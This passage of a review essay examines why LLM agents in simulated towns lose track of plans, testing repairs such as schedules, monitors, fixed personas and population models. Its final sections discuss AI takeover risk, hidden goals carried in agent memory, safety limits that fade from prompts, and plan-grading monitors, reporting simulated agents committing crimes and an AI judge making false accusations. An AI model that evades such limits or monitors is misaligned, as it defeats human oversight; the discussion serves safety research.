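| Forecasting world events, GPT-5.6 luna | 15.0 ± 8.2 ($0.26) | 31.7 ± 12.2 ($0.20) | 7.0 ± 24.1 ($0.41) |

The first three rows show some of the largest gains. On the broker's website, GPT-5.6 luna did better when it chose its own sleep (76.2) than on the schedule (68.3). But across all eight models, the schedule beat the sleep harness on both tasks that required a web browser, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that consistent (p = 0.031 and 0.023). Agents using the sleep harness sometimes skipped whole days.

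The schedule also made runs more alike. In an hourly price check, the typical spread between runs of the same model was 27.5 points with the sleep harness, 17.5 with watchers and 4.7 with the schedule. With a smaller spread, researchers need fewer runs to detect a difference between two versions of a town. But the schedule made little difference when the task was to predict sudden price moves from the news, where the spread was about 3 points with all three harnesses.

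Waking an agent doesn't guarantee that it does anything. An agent running on one of Alibaba's Qwen models did nothing at every scheduled wake-up, and another missed its notifications because it decided to wait until the comments on Reddit posts had settled. Waking can even make an agent perform worse. In the forecasting task, agents on the fixed schedule woke most often, and each time they tended to push their forecasts closer to certainty. Many of these confident forecasts were wrong. A simulated town might have a similar problem if the harness asked Ben every 15 minutes whether he still wanted to go to the café.

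Few agents set a wake-up for a date they could have known in advance. American employment figures were due on 6 March, and one GPT-5.6 terra agent set a wake-up for 13:40 that day. One minute before the price dropped in a market on interest rates, it predicted the fall. Among repeated runs of the two GPT-5.6 models, this kind of planning appeared in one run with the sleep harness, three with watchers and none with the schedule, although agents on the schedule could have added a wake-up. For Ben's appointment, it would be safer for the harness to create the wake-up from the row on his list.

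### Correcting a bad start

Some agents in ReLiveGym adopted a poor routine on the first day and kept it. One task rewarded early predictions of which Reddit posts would become popular. Agents usually chose a sleep interval at the start, and the median interval then changed by less than an hour from week to week. A Qwen agent that woke every twelve hours scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38.

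Jin and colleagues tried two ways of using feedback to correct this. One adds a daily note to the prompt listing the agent's earlier predictions and their outcomes. The other starts with three copies of the agent, accepts output each day only from the copy with the best record so far, and drops weaker copies on the second and seventh days. The table averages the results for popular posts over the six combinations of two models and three harnesses.

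| | Average gain in score | Combinations that improved | Average standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | – | 14.2 |
| Daily note on outcomes | 8.2 points | 5 of 6 | 14.7 |
| Best of three copies | 6.7 points | 6 of 6 | 8.8 |

The notes raised the average score more than selecting among copies did, but the runs remained as uneven as before. Selection made the runs steadier and cost 1.61 times as much on average, rather than three times, because the program drops copies early. Selection didn't reliably help in predicting sudden price moves, where agents had no comparable problem with bad routines.

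A town can't easily adopt this method, because Ana can't have coffee with Ben in three different ways and then forget two of them. The town also has no score for how well a week went. A smaller version might work before anyone acts. The harness could have the model write three plans for Friday and choose one that includes every row on Ben's list. That would triple the cost of the planning call and leave other costs unchanged. None of the studies discussed here tested this.

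### Nudging a town that has stalled

Ma and colleagues ran four short scenarios on GPTeam, an open-source framework whose agents observe, remember, plan and act much like those in Smallville. They first checked that each setup could succeed at least once, then ran it seven times with a 25-minute limit. Only six of the 28 runs finished without a logical flaw or an impossible action.

| Scenario | Runs completed | What happened in the others |
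|---|---|---|
| Classroom | 2 of 7 | In two, the professor never gave a due date and the students waited. In one, the students kept asking about due dates. In two, they tried impossible actions, such as using a website that didn't exist. |
| Promotion at work | 1 of 7 | In two, the manager never mentioned the promotion. In four, the employees finished their tasks but the manager promoted nobody. |
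| Finding a prom date | 2 of 7 | In two, students who had accepted a date kept considering their options. In two, they forgot and accepted someone else. In one, a student asked somebody who wasn't in the same place. |
| Surprise party | 1 of 7 | In five, the friends planned without end and held no party. In one, details such as birds and clouds distracted them. |

The students waited forever because the professor had dropped his plan to announce the homework, and without a due date they had nothing else to do. Repairing the students' memories would not have ended the loop, so when several agents get stuck together, it can help to look for an action that another agent failed to take.

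AgentDynEx adds a monitor to GPTeam. Before the run, the designer lists milestones, such as the first homework being set, and failure conditions, such as students trying to submit work online. Every 60 seconds, a language model compares the latest logs with both lists. If the run has stalled, the model may move an agent to another room or make an agent say something, and it should choose the smallest step that will help. The program adds this step to the event record that all agents observe. If the model makes the professor give a reminder, the students therefore hear it as an ordinary remark and can still ignore it.

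The evaluation used seven new scenarios with five milestones each. After one run without nudges, the system could also rewrite the setup to fix the problems it had found. The table shows the average number of milestones reached.

| | Original setup | Rewritten setup |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 0.71 | 1.14 |
| Automatic nudges | 2.43 | 2.71 |
| Nudges by a person | 3.00 | 4.86 |

With the original setup, automatic nudges more than tripled the number of milestones the runs reached, but they still missed about half. In one scenario, students kept forgetting who their partner was and agreeing to work with someone else. The monitor had the professor settle the pairs, while the run without nudges never got out of the loop.

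The human operator's advantage with a better setup came from noticing slow drift and missed chances. When a group of friends began to discuss the budget for a trip, the monitor kept pushing them to choose a destination because that milestone came first, while the operator let them finish. Ma and colleagues ran each scenario only once per condition, and the operator's lead over the monitor with the original setup was not statistically significant.

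The main score is partly circular, since the monitor pushes the agents towards the same milestones that the researchers count. It shows that nudging works but not that a nudged town is more believable. To check for lost spontaneity, three of the researchers looked for behaviour that nobody had written into the setup, such as cheating on homework. They found such behaviour in three of the five milestones reached without nudges and in 11 of the 17 reached with automatic nudges. With only five milestones in the group without nudges, the comparison could easily miss a real loss of spontaneity.

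The monitor also writes lines for the characters. When it makes the professor announce the homework, the log records this as his own remark, and other agents remember it that way. This is harmless if the researcher wants to see how students react to a late-work policy, but the simulation can no longer show whether a busy professor would forget the announcement. Ma and colleagues report that in a separate study with five former teaching assistants, 12 of 17 automatic nudges got the simulation moving again and none changed its social outcome. The other five came before agents had responded to the previous nudge and had no effect.

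An entropy-based detector needs no milestones, but it might overlook students who wait for homework while chatting about something new each minute. Milestones catch that stall but miss problems the designer did not expect, so a long run could use both.

### A rule that permits silence

Ma and colleagues also changed a GPTeam instruction that required agents to give priority to answering other characters whenever silence would be rude. The new prompt leaves the response to the character's personality and mood, and permits agents to ignore a message, dismiss it or answer aggressively. The edit adds no model calls.

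It also shows that designers can mistake the effects of their own instructions for the effects of training. Before blaming instruction tuning for endless goodbyes, an evaluator should search the system prompt for rules like this one. Ma and colleagues didn't compare runs with and without the edit, so its effect is unknown. The edit could also push agents too far the other way. In the first version of one teaching assistant's simulation, a frustrated student behaved so aggressively that the participant thought a real student would face disciplinary action. The new rule may or may not have contributed. Lowering the aggression in the student's description, together with other changes, made the second version more realistic.

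### Keeping the character in view

The simplest repair for role drift is to paste the original persona, unchanged, into every prompt. This keeps an inaccurate summary from becoming the only description of Isabella. The rest of the prompt can still make her drift from the persona, as happened to Goel and Zhu's characters, so an evaluator who re-inserts it should also shorten the records around it.

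A fixed persona creates a new problem when an agent has reason to change. Suppose Ben's description says that he enjoys a beer, but he decides to stop drinking after an illness. The harness will still supply the old description every morning. If the model follows it, Ben will look stable only because his experiences don't affect his behavior.

E2Sim deals with this by dividing a character's profile into a fixed part and a changing part. Background, personality, habits and a long-term aspiration are fixed. Goals, plans, interests, relationships and known facts can change, and the program keeps a history of changes to goals, plans and interests. A fact enters an agent's record only when the agent could have learned it, so a researcher's colleague can't react to a failed experiment before hearing about it. In the example of Ben, the decision to stop drinking would go into the changing part,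 and the prompt would contain both parts.

Gong and colleagues ask for both continuity, meaning that later behaviour reflects what has happened, and development, meaning that events lead to something new instead of repeating. They ran ten agents for 60 simulated days on GPT-5.6 luna and compared them with four systems that only prompted the same model to write the characters' days.

| | Near-duplicate actions | Meaningful chains of events per 1,000 agent time slots | Consistency score (0–100) |
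|---|---|---|---|
| E2Sim | 22.3% | 21.4 | 52.06 |
| Full history in the prompt | 73.5% | 3.9 | 56.51 |
| The same, with warnings about known errors | 62.8% | 10.3 | 52.87 |
| A separate history for each agent | 60.5% | 8.3 | 54.24 |
| A summary and the last three days | 71.0% | 6.4 | 47.75 |

Replacing the full history with a summary, or with a separate history for each agent, reduced repetition much less than E2Sim did. E2Sim had no advantage on the consistency score, which measures whether changes in an agent's behaviour follow from its earlier experience. All five systems also had similar rates of unsupported change. The evidence therefore supports E2Sim as a repair for loops more than for role drift. It comes from one run per system, and the same model wrote the characters' lives and judged them.

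The system with the highest consistency score also repeated itself most. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued E2Sim for 14 days without letting agents form new long-term goals. Consistency rose from 53.6 to 58.5, while the average new chain of events shrank from 8.7 actions to 2.0. By the second week, agents had no active project in 30 per cent of their time slots, compared with 1 per cent in the full system. One character, Mei, had organised cover for colleagues' breaks but ended up taking repeated breaks herself. An agent that does so little gives a judge few contradictions to find, so evaluators should report a measure of activity alongside any consistency score.

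### Opinions held outside the text

A population can drift even if no single character does. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) studies this in simulations of public reactions on social media. In an earlier simulator, MF-LLM, one model writes users' posts while another rewrites a paragraph describing the public mood. A phrase such as "the debate is intensifying" doesn't specify how many users are neutral or angry, and small misreadings build up.

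Zhang and colleagues give an argument for why such a system gets stuck. Suppose that agents lean on average towards the majority view by at least η, and that the summary understates the majority's share by at most ε. After the last outside news, the expected change in that share at each step is then at least

η − ε

If agents lean toward the majority by 1 percentage point and the summary loses at most 0.2 points, the majority grows by at least 0.8 points per step on average. Much of this conclusion comes from assuming that agents follow the majority, but the argument does show why an accurate summary doesn't prevent the drift.

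Their system, M2Sim, keeps the public mood as a list of proportions, which a separately trained model updates at each step. To compare simulated with real behaviour, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the simulated mix of actions matches the real one and is 0 when the two are identical:

KL = Σ p_real ln( p_real / p_simulated )

If 70 per cent of real users comment and 30 per cent repost, a simulation that reverses these shares has a divergence of 0.34. Over long runs, M2Sim reduced the divergence from MF-LLM's 1.249 to 0.309. Over short runs the two were nearly equal, at 0.045 and 0.049, so a short test would have missed most of the benefit. When public opinion reversed partway through, M2Sim reduced the divergence from 1.643 to 0.543.

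M2Sim matches crowd behavior much better than individual actions. On long runs, its accuracy score for classifying single actions (micro-F1) was 0.639, against 0.615 for MF-LLM. It generates opinions for whoever is active and doesn't follow a particular person from step to step, so it can't correct role drift like Isabella's interest in literature. It also learns from records of real events, which an invented town doesn't have.

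Another repair is to train the model that writes the agents' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to favour actions whose later effects matched the real crowd. Without this part of the training, the long-run divergence rose from 0.309 to 0.587. However, the training aimed for a realistic crowd rather than a steady character. Krabbe and Shi trained for personality but saw no improvement in role-playing. Where such training works, the character no longer depends on space in the prompt, but it becomes harder to edit, because retraining a model takes much longer than the minute needed to change a line of Isabella's persona.

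### Paying for reliability

More elaborate programs need more model calls. In each time slot, E2Sim proposes work goals in one step and private goals in another, then uses further steps to choose between them, write several possible courses of action and judge the result. AgentDynEx's monitor reviews a 25-minute run about 25 times, in addition to status checks every 30 seconds.

More calls don't always cost more, because prompt length also affects the bill. Simulating the same ten characters for seven days cost $6.83 with E2Sim and $102.69 with Concordia, an earlier simulation framework. At E2Sim's rate, simulating 25 agents for 15 days would cost about $37, if the cost per agent per day stayed constant. In ReLiveGym, spending and scores were almost unrelated across models and harnesses (correlations between −0.22 and 0.09). Paying for more frequent thinking often doesn't improve results,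 though a well-chosen trigger may be worth the money.

Repairs can also distort a researcher's conclusions, which is harder to see. Gong and colleagues noticed that models prefer favourable outcomes, so characters finished projects far too quickly. E2Sim therefore has the model write several outcomes, from good to bad, and picks one at random. In the 14-day continuation, removing the random choice cut the share of actions that didn't turn out as the agent had stated from 49 to 19 per cent, and raised exact repetition from 2 to 8 per cent. The setbacks make the characters' lives less monotonous, but the designer's rule determines how often they happen. A researcher who used E2Sim to study how often projects fail would mostly be measuring that rule.

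If the log marks every line written by the program, the evaluator can report how many promises an agent kept unprompted, how many it kept after a reminder and how many it missed. Suppose the agents in a town keep 40 of 100 promises without a reminder list and 85 with one. A game designer who wants characters to turn up can use the list. A researcher who wants to know how many people would come to a neighbourhood meeting can't treat either number as a forecast, because real people both forget and use calendars. The researcher needs attendance figures from real meetings and should adjust the reminders until the agents' attendance matches them, even if more agents then stay at home.

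## What the failures say about persistence that rests on memory

In most of the repairs that worked, a program outside the model took over the job of keeping the plan. This suggests that the agents' own hold on their plans was weak, and the case for that view takes three steps:

1. An aim that exists only as stored text can guide an action only if the harness puts the text into the prompt.
2. Retrieval sometimes fails.
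3. An agent's aim therefore lasts only as well as its retrieval works.

Park and colleagues name several points at which the Valentine's party could have failed. Isabella had to remember to invite people, the guests had to remember the invitation, and those who remembered it had to decide to go. The argument that persistence rests on memory accounts for each of these steps except the decision to go.

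### Checking the argument against the cases

Tom's doubts about the party fit the claim that an aim has to be in the prompt, since the harness had stored the news but didn't retrieve it. However, an agent may do the right thing without the memory. A guest who drinks coffee at the café every day at five will be there out of habit. A partner can also remind the agent, as Maria could have done if Klaus had forgotten her invitation. A joint plan is stored in two memory streams, and retrieving it from either one may be enough.

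These possibilities fit into one formula:

P(agent keeps the plan) = r·u + (1 − r)·b

Here r is the probability that the plan is in the prompt, u is the probability that the model acts on it when it is, and b is the probability that the agent does the same thing without it. In the invented test of Ben's Friday plan, the café appeared in 18 of 20 plans with the promise in the prompt and in one of 20 without it. If the harness retrieves the promise on 60 per cent of such mornings, Ben plans the visit with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Perfect retrieval would raise this to 0.9. But if the café appeared in only four of 20 plans with the promise in the prompt, the probability would be 0.14, and perfect retrieval would raise it only to 0.2.

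The conclusion that an aim lasts only as well as retrieval works therefore holds when u is high and b is low. In some reported cases u was low. One AI Village agent sent the same feedback twice despite a rule in its memory, and another agent slept for three weeks even though every prompt included its daily duty.

The value of r is harder to find. Park and colleagues list failed retrieval among the most common errors in Smallville, but none of the papers on long simulations reports how often agents fail to retrieve an appointment. A designer can set r to 1 for any single aim by pasting it into every prompt. But several hundred promises, errands and friendships would fill the prompt, and the harness would again have to choose among them.

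### Other ways to read the failures

There is good evidence that the faults belong to particular models and harnesses and will shrink. A fixed schedule more than doubled the average score of Claude Haiku 4.5 on the daily digest, and newer models in the AI Village appear to abandon fewer goals. But however good the model is, an agent's aim still depends on its memory, so Ben's promise is gone if someone deletes its row from his list.

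Something that depends on a record can still be secure. A bank balance exists only as a record, but few people call their savings fragile, because banks keep several copies and compare them. Most of the harnesses described so far don't keep several copies of an agent's promises or compare them. The optimist is probably right about the direction of change, if designers add such checks rather than relying only on better models.

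People also forget parties, and if only five of twelve human guests had come, nobody would have concluded that people have no lasting aims. The studies can't show whether agents forget more than people do, because none of the researchers gave people the same invitations and counted who came. The closest comparison is by Goel and Zhu, whose human players stayed believable over 40 episodes while models with full records became less so, but believability scores don't measure whether players keep their promises.

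Agents may differ from people more in how they forget than in how much. Tom remembered what he had to discuss at the party but was unsure whether there was a party. A person who remembered the first fact would normally infer the second. People also rely on written records, and someone who loses a diary may miss a week of appointments. This comparison makes it hard to conclude from a missed party that an agent has no aims, but it doesn't make the agents more reliable.

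Loops and fixed manners suggest the opposite problem, where an agent has enough persistence but the wrong things persist. Isabella Rodriguez in GATSim kept raising a film she had already arranged to see, and Mei Lin kept greeting her husband like an acquaintance.

### What training keeps and what memory loses

Some of the cases, but not all, fit one possible explanation, that whatever comes from training lasts and whatever the harness stores gets lost. Park and colleagues' list of common errors suggests this explanation, since their agents failed to retrieve memories that the harness had stored and inherited overly formal speech from the model.

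| What might last | Where it exists | When the model receives it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite manner in Smallville | The model's weights | Every call | Mei Lin greeted her husband formally |
| Original persona in MicroVerse | A fixed text in the prompt | Every tick | It stayed in view, but some agents revised their editable copy |
| Party invitation in Smallville | The memory stream | Only after retrieval | Four interested guests made no plan to go |
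| A recurring topic in GATSim | The memory store | Whenever a similar topic comes up | Each retrieval extended the memory's life |

The persona in MicroVerse is the clearest counter-example. It is stored text, but the harness can't lose it because it never has to be selected over other memories. The recurring topic is another. It survives in an ordinary memory store because the agent keeps coming back to it. A better distinction is between what enters every call and what the harness has to select. Training puts the polite manner into every call and a fixed prompt does the same for the persona, but the harness has to select the invitation each time.

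An evaluator could test this by putting the party invitation into the fixed prompt and a new trait, such as "Mei is blunt with her husband", into the memory stream. If where information is stored matters more than where it came from, the invitation should last and the bluntness should come and go. The evaluator could then move the trait into the fixed prompt as well. Any formality that remained would suggest that the model's training was still counteracting the prompt.

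Including the original profile in every call doesn't guarantee stability either, since some MicroVerse agents still revised their profiles. Ng and colleagues suspect that showing the original and revised profiles together may imply that change is expected.

A model's training can also affect what its agents store in memory. Ng and colleagues designed their study around the prediction that ruthless characters would add protective limits more often than helpful characters would add harmful ones, but they haven't yet tested it properly. If the prediction is right, the model's trained preferences enter the profile as the character's own words, and later prompts include them as part of the character. Isabella's "interest" in literature may have the same origin. An evaluator who finds a lasting trait in the memory store can't assume that it came from the agent's experiences.

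### Three tests of a persisting aim

An evaluator can test how firmly an agent holds an aim by trying to dislodge it in copies of the town. In the delay test, the agent encounters nothing related to the aim for several simulated days, and the evaluator checks whether it still acts when the time comes. In the distraction test, something else takes up the agent's attention shortly before it is due to act. In the record test, the evaluator replays the run once for each entry that mentions the aim, deleting only that entry each time.

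No published run includes all three tests, but the logs allow a partial answer for two aims: Isabella's plan to give a Valentine's party, and the GATSim agent's trip to the supermarket, which it missed on Tuesday and made on Wednesday.

| Test | Isabella's party | The supermarket trip |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | One night, during which the party was still a current topic | One night |
| Distraction | Passed: other people's suggestions didn't stop the party | Passed: a traffic jam stopped the trip, and the agent rescheduled it |
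| Loss of one record | Untried, but several records mentioned the party | Untried, and a single chain of notes carried the errand |

Isabella was unlikely to drop her plan for a party, because Park and colleagues had written it into her initial description and it then appeared in her plans, her conversations and her guests' memories. The errand depended only on a chain of two reflections and a plan, and if any of these had left it out, the agent would probably not have gone.

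Separate records are much more reliable than a chain, even when every record is equally reliable. Suppose each record works with probability 0.9. A chain of three works only if all three do, which has probability 0.9³, or 73 per cent. If any one of three independent records is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 per cent. Isabella's records weren't really independent, because the harness ranked them all by the same rule, but the example shows why a second copy of Ben's promise may help more than a better score for the first.

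An aim can pass the tests without being sensible. For example, Klaus's aim of eating a third lunch might persist through a delay, a distraction and the loss of any one memory. The evaluator should also check that the agent stops when it has achieved the aim and that it can give the aim up for a good reason. A cold is a good reason, so Ben's message that he has one isn't a failure of persistence.

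### Agents that work on long tasks

Progress on long tasks seems to contradict the pessimistic argument. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that agents can complete half the time. By 2026 its estimates for the strongest models had grown to many hours. We would expect an agent that can do a day's programming to remember a plan to have coffee on Friday.

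METR's figure, though, measures how long a skilled person would need, and the agent may finish much sooner. The agent also usually has one goal and one continuous run. Ben has to get through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, which have nothing to do with his promise.

The work itself may also record much of the plan. A half-written program stays on the disk, and a failing test keeps failing until someone fixes the fault. An agent that had lost all its notes could run the tests to find out what was left to do. Nothing in Ben's town records his plans this way, because the café looks the same whether or not he has promised to go there.

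Voyager, a GPT-4 agent that plays Minecraft, keeps its progress in a similar way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe how its program gives the model a permanent final goal, which includes discovering "as many diverse things as possible". When Voyager crafts a new item, the program adds the instructions to a library, and the agent can later call them as a single action. The library preserves skills that have already worked in the game, so it would not help Voyager remember a plan to meet another player at noon.

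Files alone don't seem to be enough for persistence. AI Village agents wrote handoff notes and onboarding guides, then rarely opened them again. A programming agent, by contrast, runs its tests as part of its normal routine, so it finds unfinished work without having to remember that it exists.

A direct test would give an agent the same programming job twice and interrupt it halfway each time with unrelated work. In one version, the project's tests and task list stay on disk. In the other, the evaluator removes them and leaves the agent only its own notes. If the agent finishes far less often in the second version, it was relying on the files for much of its plan. None of the studies of long runs described here includes this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the progress on long tasks would carry over to a simulated town.

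### Do these agents have aims at all?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini use the term "language agents" for Smallville's residents and similar systems. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), they ascribe beliefs, desires and plans to these agents, but add that their safety arguments require only that the agents behave as though they had such states. *AI Wellbeing* makes the stronger claim that the agents plausibly have them. The best candidate for a belief is a declarative sentence in the memory stream, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence of the form "You desire that P".

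Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test the claim that language agents have beliefs and desires against several theories of mind. Robert Stalnaker's, one of the more permissive, holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Jerry Fodor's stricter theory requires internal states that have meaning and causal powers and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents satisfy both. Their main example is Isabella, whose many conversations would be hard to explain without the goal of holding a party. They slightly overstate the case by writing that she met and invited every resident. Park and colleagues found that only twelve of the other 24 knew about the party by the end.

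The absentees are a harder case, because they had the news of the party in memory and could discuss it in an interview. They had the relevant beliefs and desires if these are stored sentences, but it is doubtful that they did if these are dispositions to act, since four of them expressed interest and still made no plan to go. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that a sentence's presence in memory directly shapes behaviour, but this is true only of sentences that the harness retrieves.

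They could reply that people too have beliefs that fail to come to mind at the right moment. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives this reply some support. We often ascribe a belief because of a stable pattern of behaviour, as with a friend who avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, so one lapse doesn't refute it. But long simulations cast doubt on whether agents have such stable patterns. A disposition to visit Ana isn't very robust if it disappears when a neighbour says hello, and in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein themselves treat it as an open question whether language models have robust dispositions to act.

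Several replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that having a mental state takes more than storing a sentence. Bradley (2025) argues in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* that the agents' behaviour and architecture raise doubts about whether they have the relevant mental states. Agents that go for lunch every half hour would support him, since they break an obvious rule of everyday psychology, that people who have just eaten don't go for lunch. However, Fodor's condition requires such rules to be only "largely" true, and nobody has counted how often the agents break them. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, the philosopher Patrick Butlin accepts that many language agents are agents but thinks that desire takes more than a represented goal.

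Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent. On that view, the failures matter more than a count of missed parties would suggest. Tom's remarks about Sam contradicted each other, and so did parts of the GATSim mother's plan for the school pickup. Smallville had no step that compared new memories with old ones and resolved contradictions. E2Sim's program does some of this when it changes two agents' plans together, but Shea's condition concerns the agent, so the program's work counts towards it only if the program is part of the agent.

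In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds instead describe a chatbot as playing a character, and illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model need not settle on any object. It only has to give answers that fit the earlier ones, and if the user regenerates its last answer, it may name a different object.

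Rajiv's excuse for missing the party may be an answer of this kind. An evaluator could check by asking ten copies of him the same question. If they gave five different reasons, the evaluator would be unwise to treat any of them as the cause of his absence. If they all mentioned the show, the evaluator would still need to confirm from the saved prompts that it had influenced his plans.

Some positions fall between these two. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that models can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts, where they have beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's motion-planning software does. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that our everyday habit of ascribing beliefs and desires to models is a reasonable starting point that evidence can overturn, but recommends more caution about ascribing consciousness.

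The failures alone don't settle the dispute, because each side can describe them. For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Ben has a belief that didn't influence him on Friday. For Shanahan and colleagues, the model was playing Ben from a script with a line missing. Which description is right matters most for wellbeing. On the theory that a life goes well when its desires are satisfied, deleting Ben's promise might remove a desire rather than frustrate one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss a version of this theory that counts only desires that come from reasoning towards a goal, not from rote habit. On that version, a resident stuck in a loop would gain nothing from completing it again. An evaluator who only wants to know whether Ben will turn up doesn't need to resolve any of this.

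### Fragile aims and fragile limits

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that language agents are safer than other designs because people can read their goals. A designer writes the goal in plain English instead of encoding it in a mathematical reward, adds limits such as "Do not harm humans", and can inspect the agent's plans. They start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that, if someone builds artificial general intelligence, the risk of people permanently losing control of it is about 10 per cent (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95). They reduce the first three factors, which represent the difficulty of building safe systems, the chance that some seek power, and the chance that this succeeds, and get 0.05 per cent in their bolder version and 1.9 per cent in their cautious one.

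The paper argues that a model with secret goals of its own could pursue a long-term plan only by writing it into the agent's memory, where people could read it. This argument seems stronger if the harness also loses track of plans, because the hidden plan might then be lost as easily as Ben's promise.

Forgetting may not protect against harmful plans for long, because the repairs work for any plan. A commitment list or a fixed schedule would help an agent pursue a harmful aim as much as keep a coffee appointment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents would need enough memory to keep and update long-term plans before they could reach general intelligence, and they suggest improving memory rather than reasoning as a safer route. But better memory would also remove the protection that forgetting provides.

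The limits are also stored as text and can fade in the same way. Unreliable retrieval harms a limit more than it harms most aims. If the harness retrieves any given sentence with a probability of 0.9, independently each time, an aim that the agent can take up on any of ten occasions will almost certainly be retrieved at least once, which is enough. A limit has to be in the prompt on every occasion when the agent might break it, and the probability of that over ten occasions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An appointment that can only be kept at one hour is an exception, because it is as likely to be missing from the prompt as a limit is on a single occasion.

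The little evidence on limits that stay in agents' prompts is mixed. Ng and colleagues report the net change in moral boundaries for five groups of characters in their first set of pilot runs, and no group ended with fewer than it started with at any level of water loss. That is encouraging, but the totals include boundaries of every kind and can hide removals. Emergence World's prompts also stated that violence was criminal, yet several of its towns had hundreds of crimes. Repeating a limit in every prompt keeps it from getting lost, but the model still has to follow it.

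Reading the memory is also less informative than the 2023 paper suggests. The memory may contain aims that never reach a prompt, and may not mention a trained tendency that affects every reply. Gemini 3.1's list of threads to avoid shows that a note can also lose its original meaning. Anyone inspecting an agent therefore needs the saved prompts as well as the stored text. The paper also assumes that the model doesn't know its outputs are driving an agent, but Emergence World's prompts told the agent which model it ran on and what would kill it.

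A limit that a program can check doesn't have to depend on an agent's memory. Akkil and colleagues built their town so that certain actions are possible only under set conditions. For example, the program blocks an agent from voting anywhere but the town hall, whatever the agent's reasoning. The researchers could have blocked theft and arson the same way but left them possible in order to study them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose having another model grade each plan for danger and stop the agent if a plan fails. That would cover limits that are harder to program, such as a ban on deceiving neighbours, but the AI judge's false accusations in the mixed town suggest it would be less reliable.
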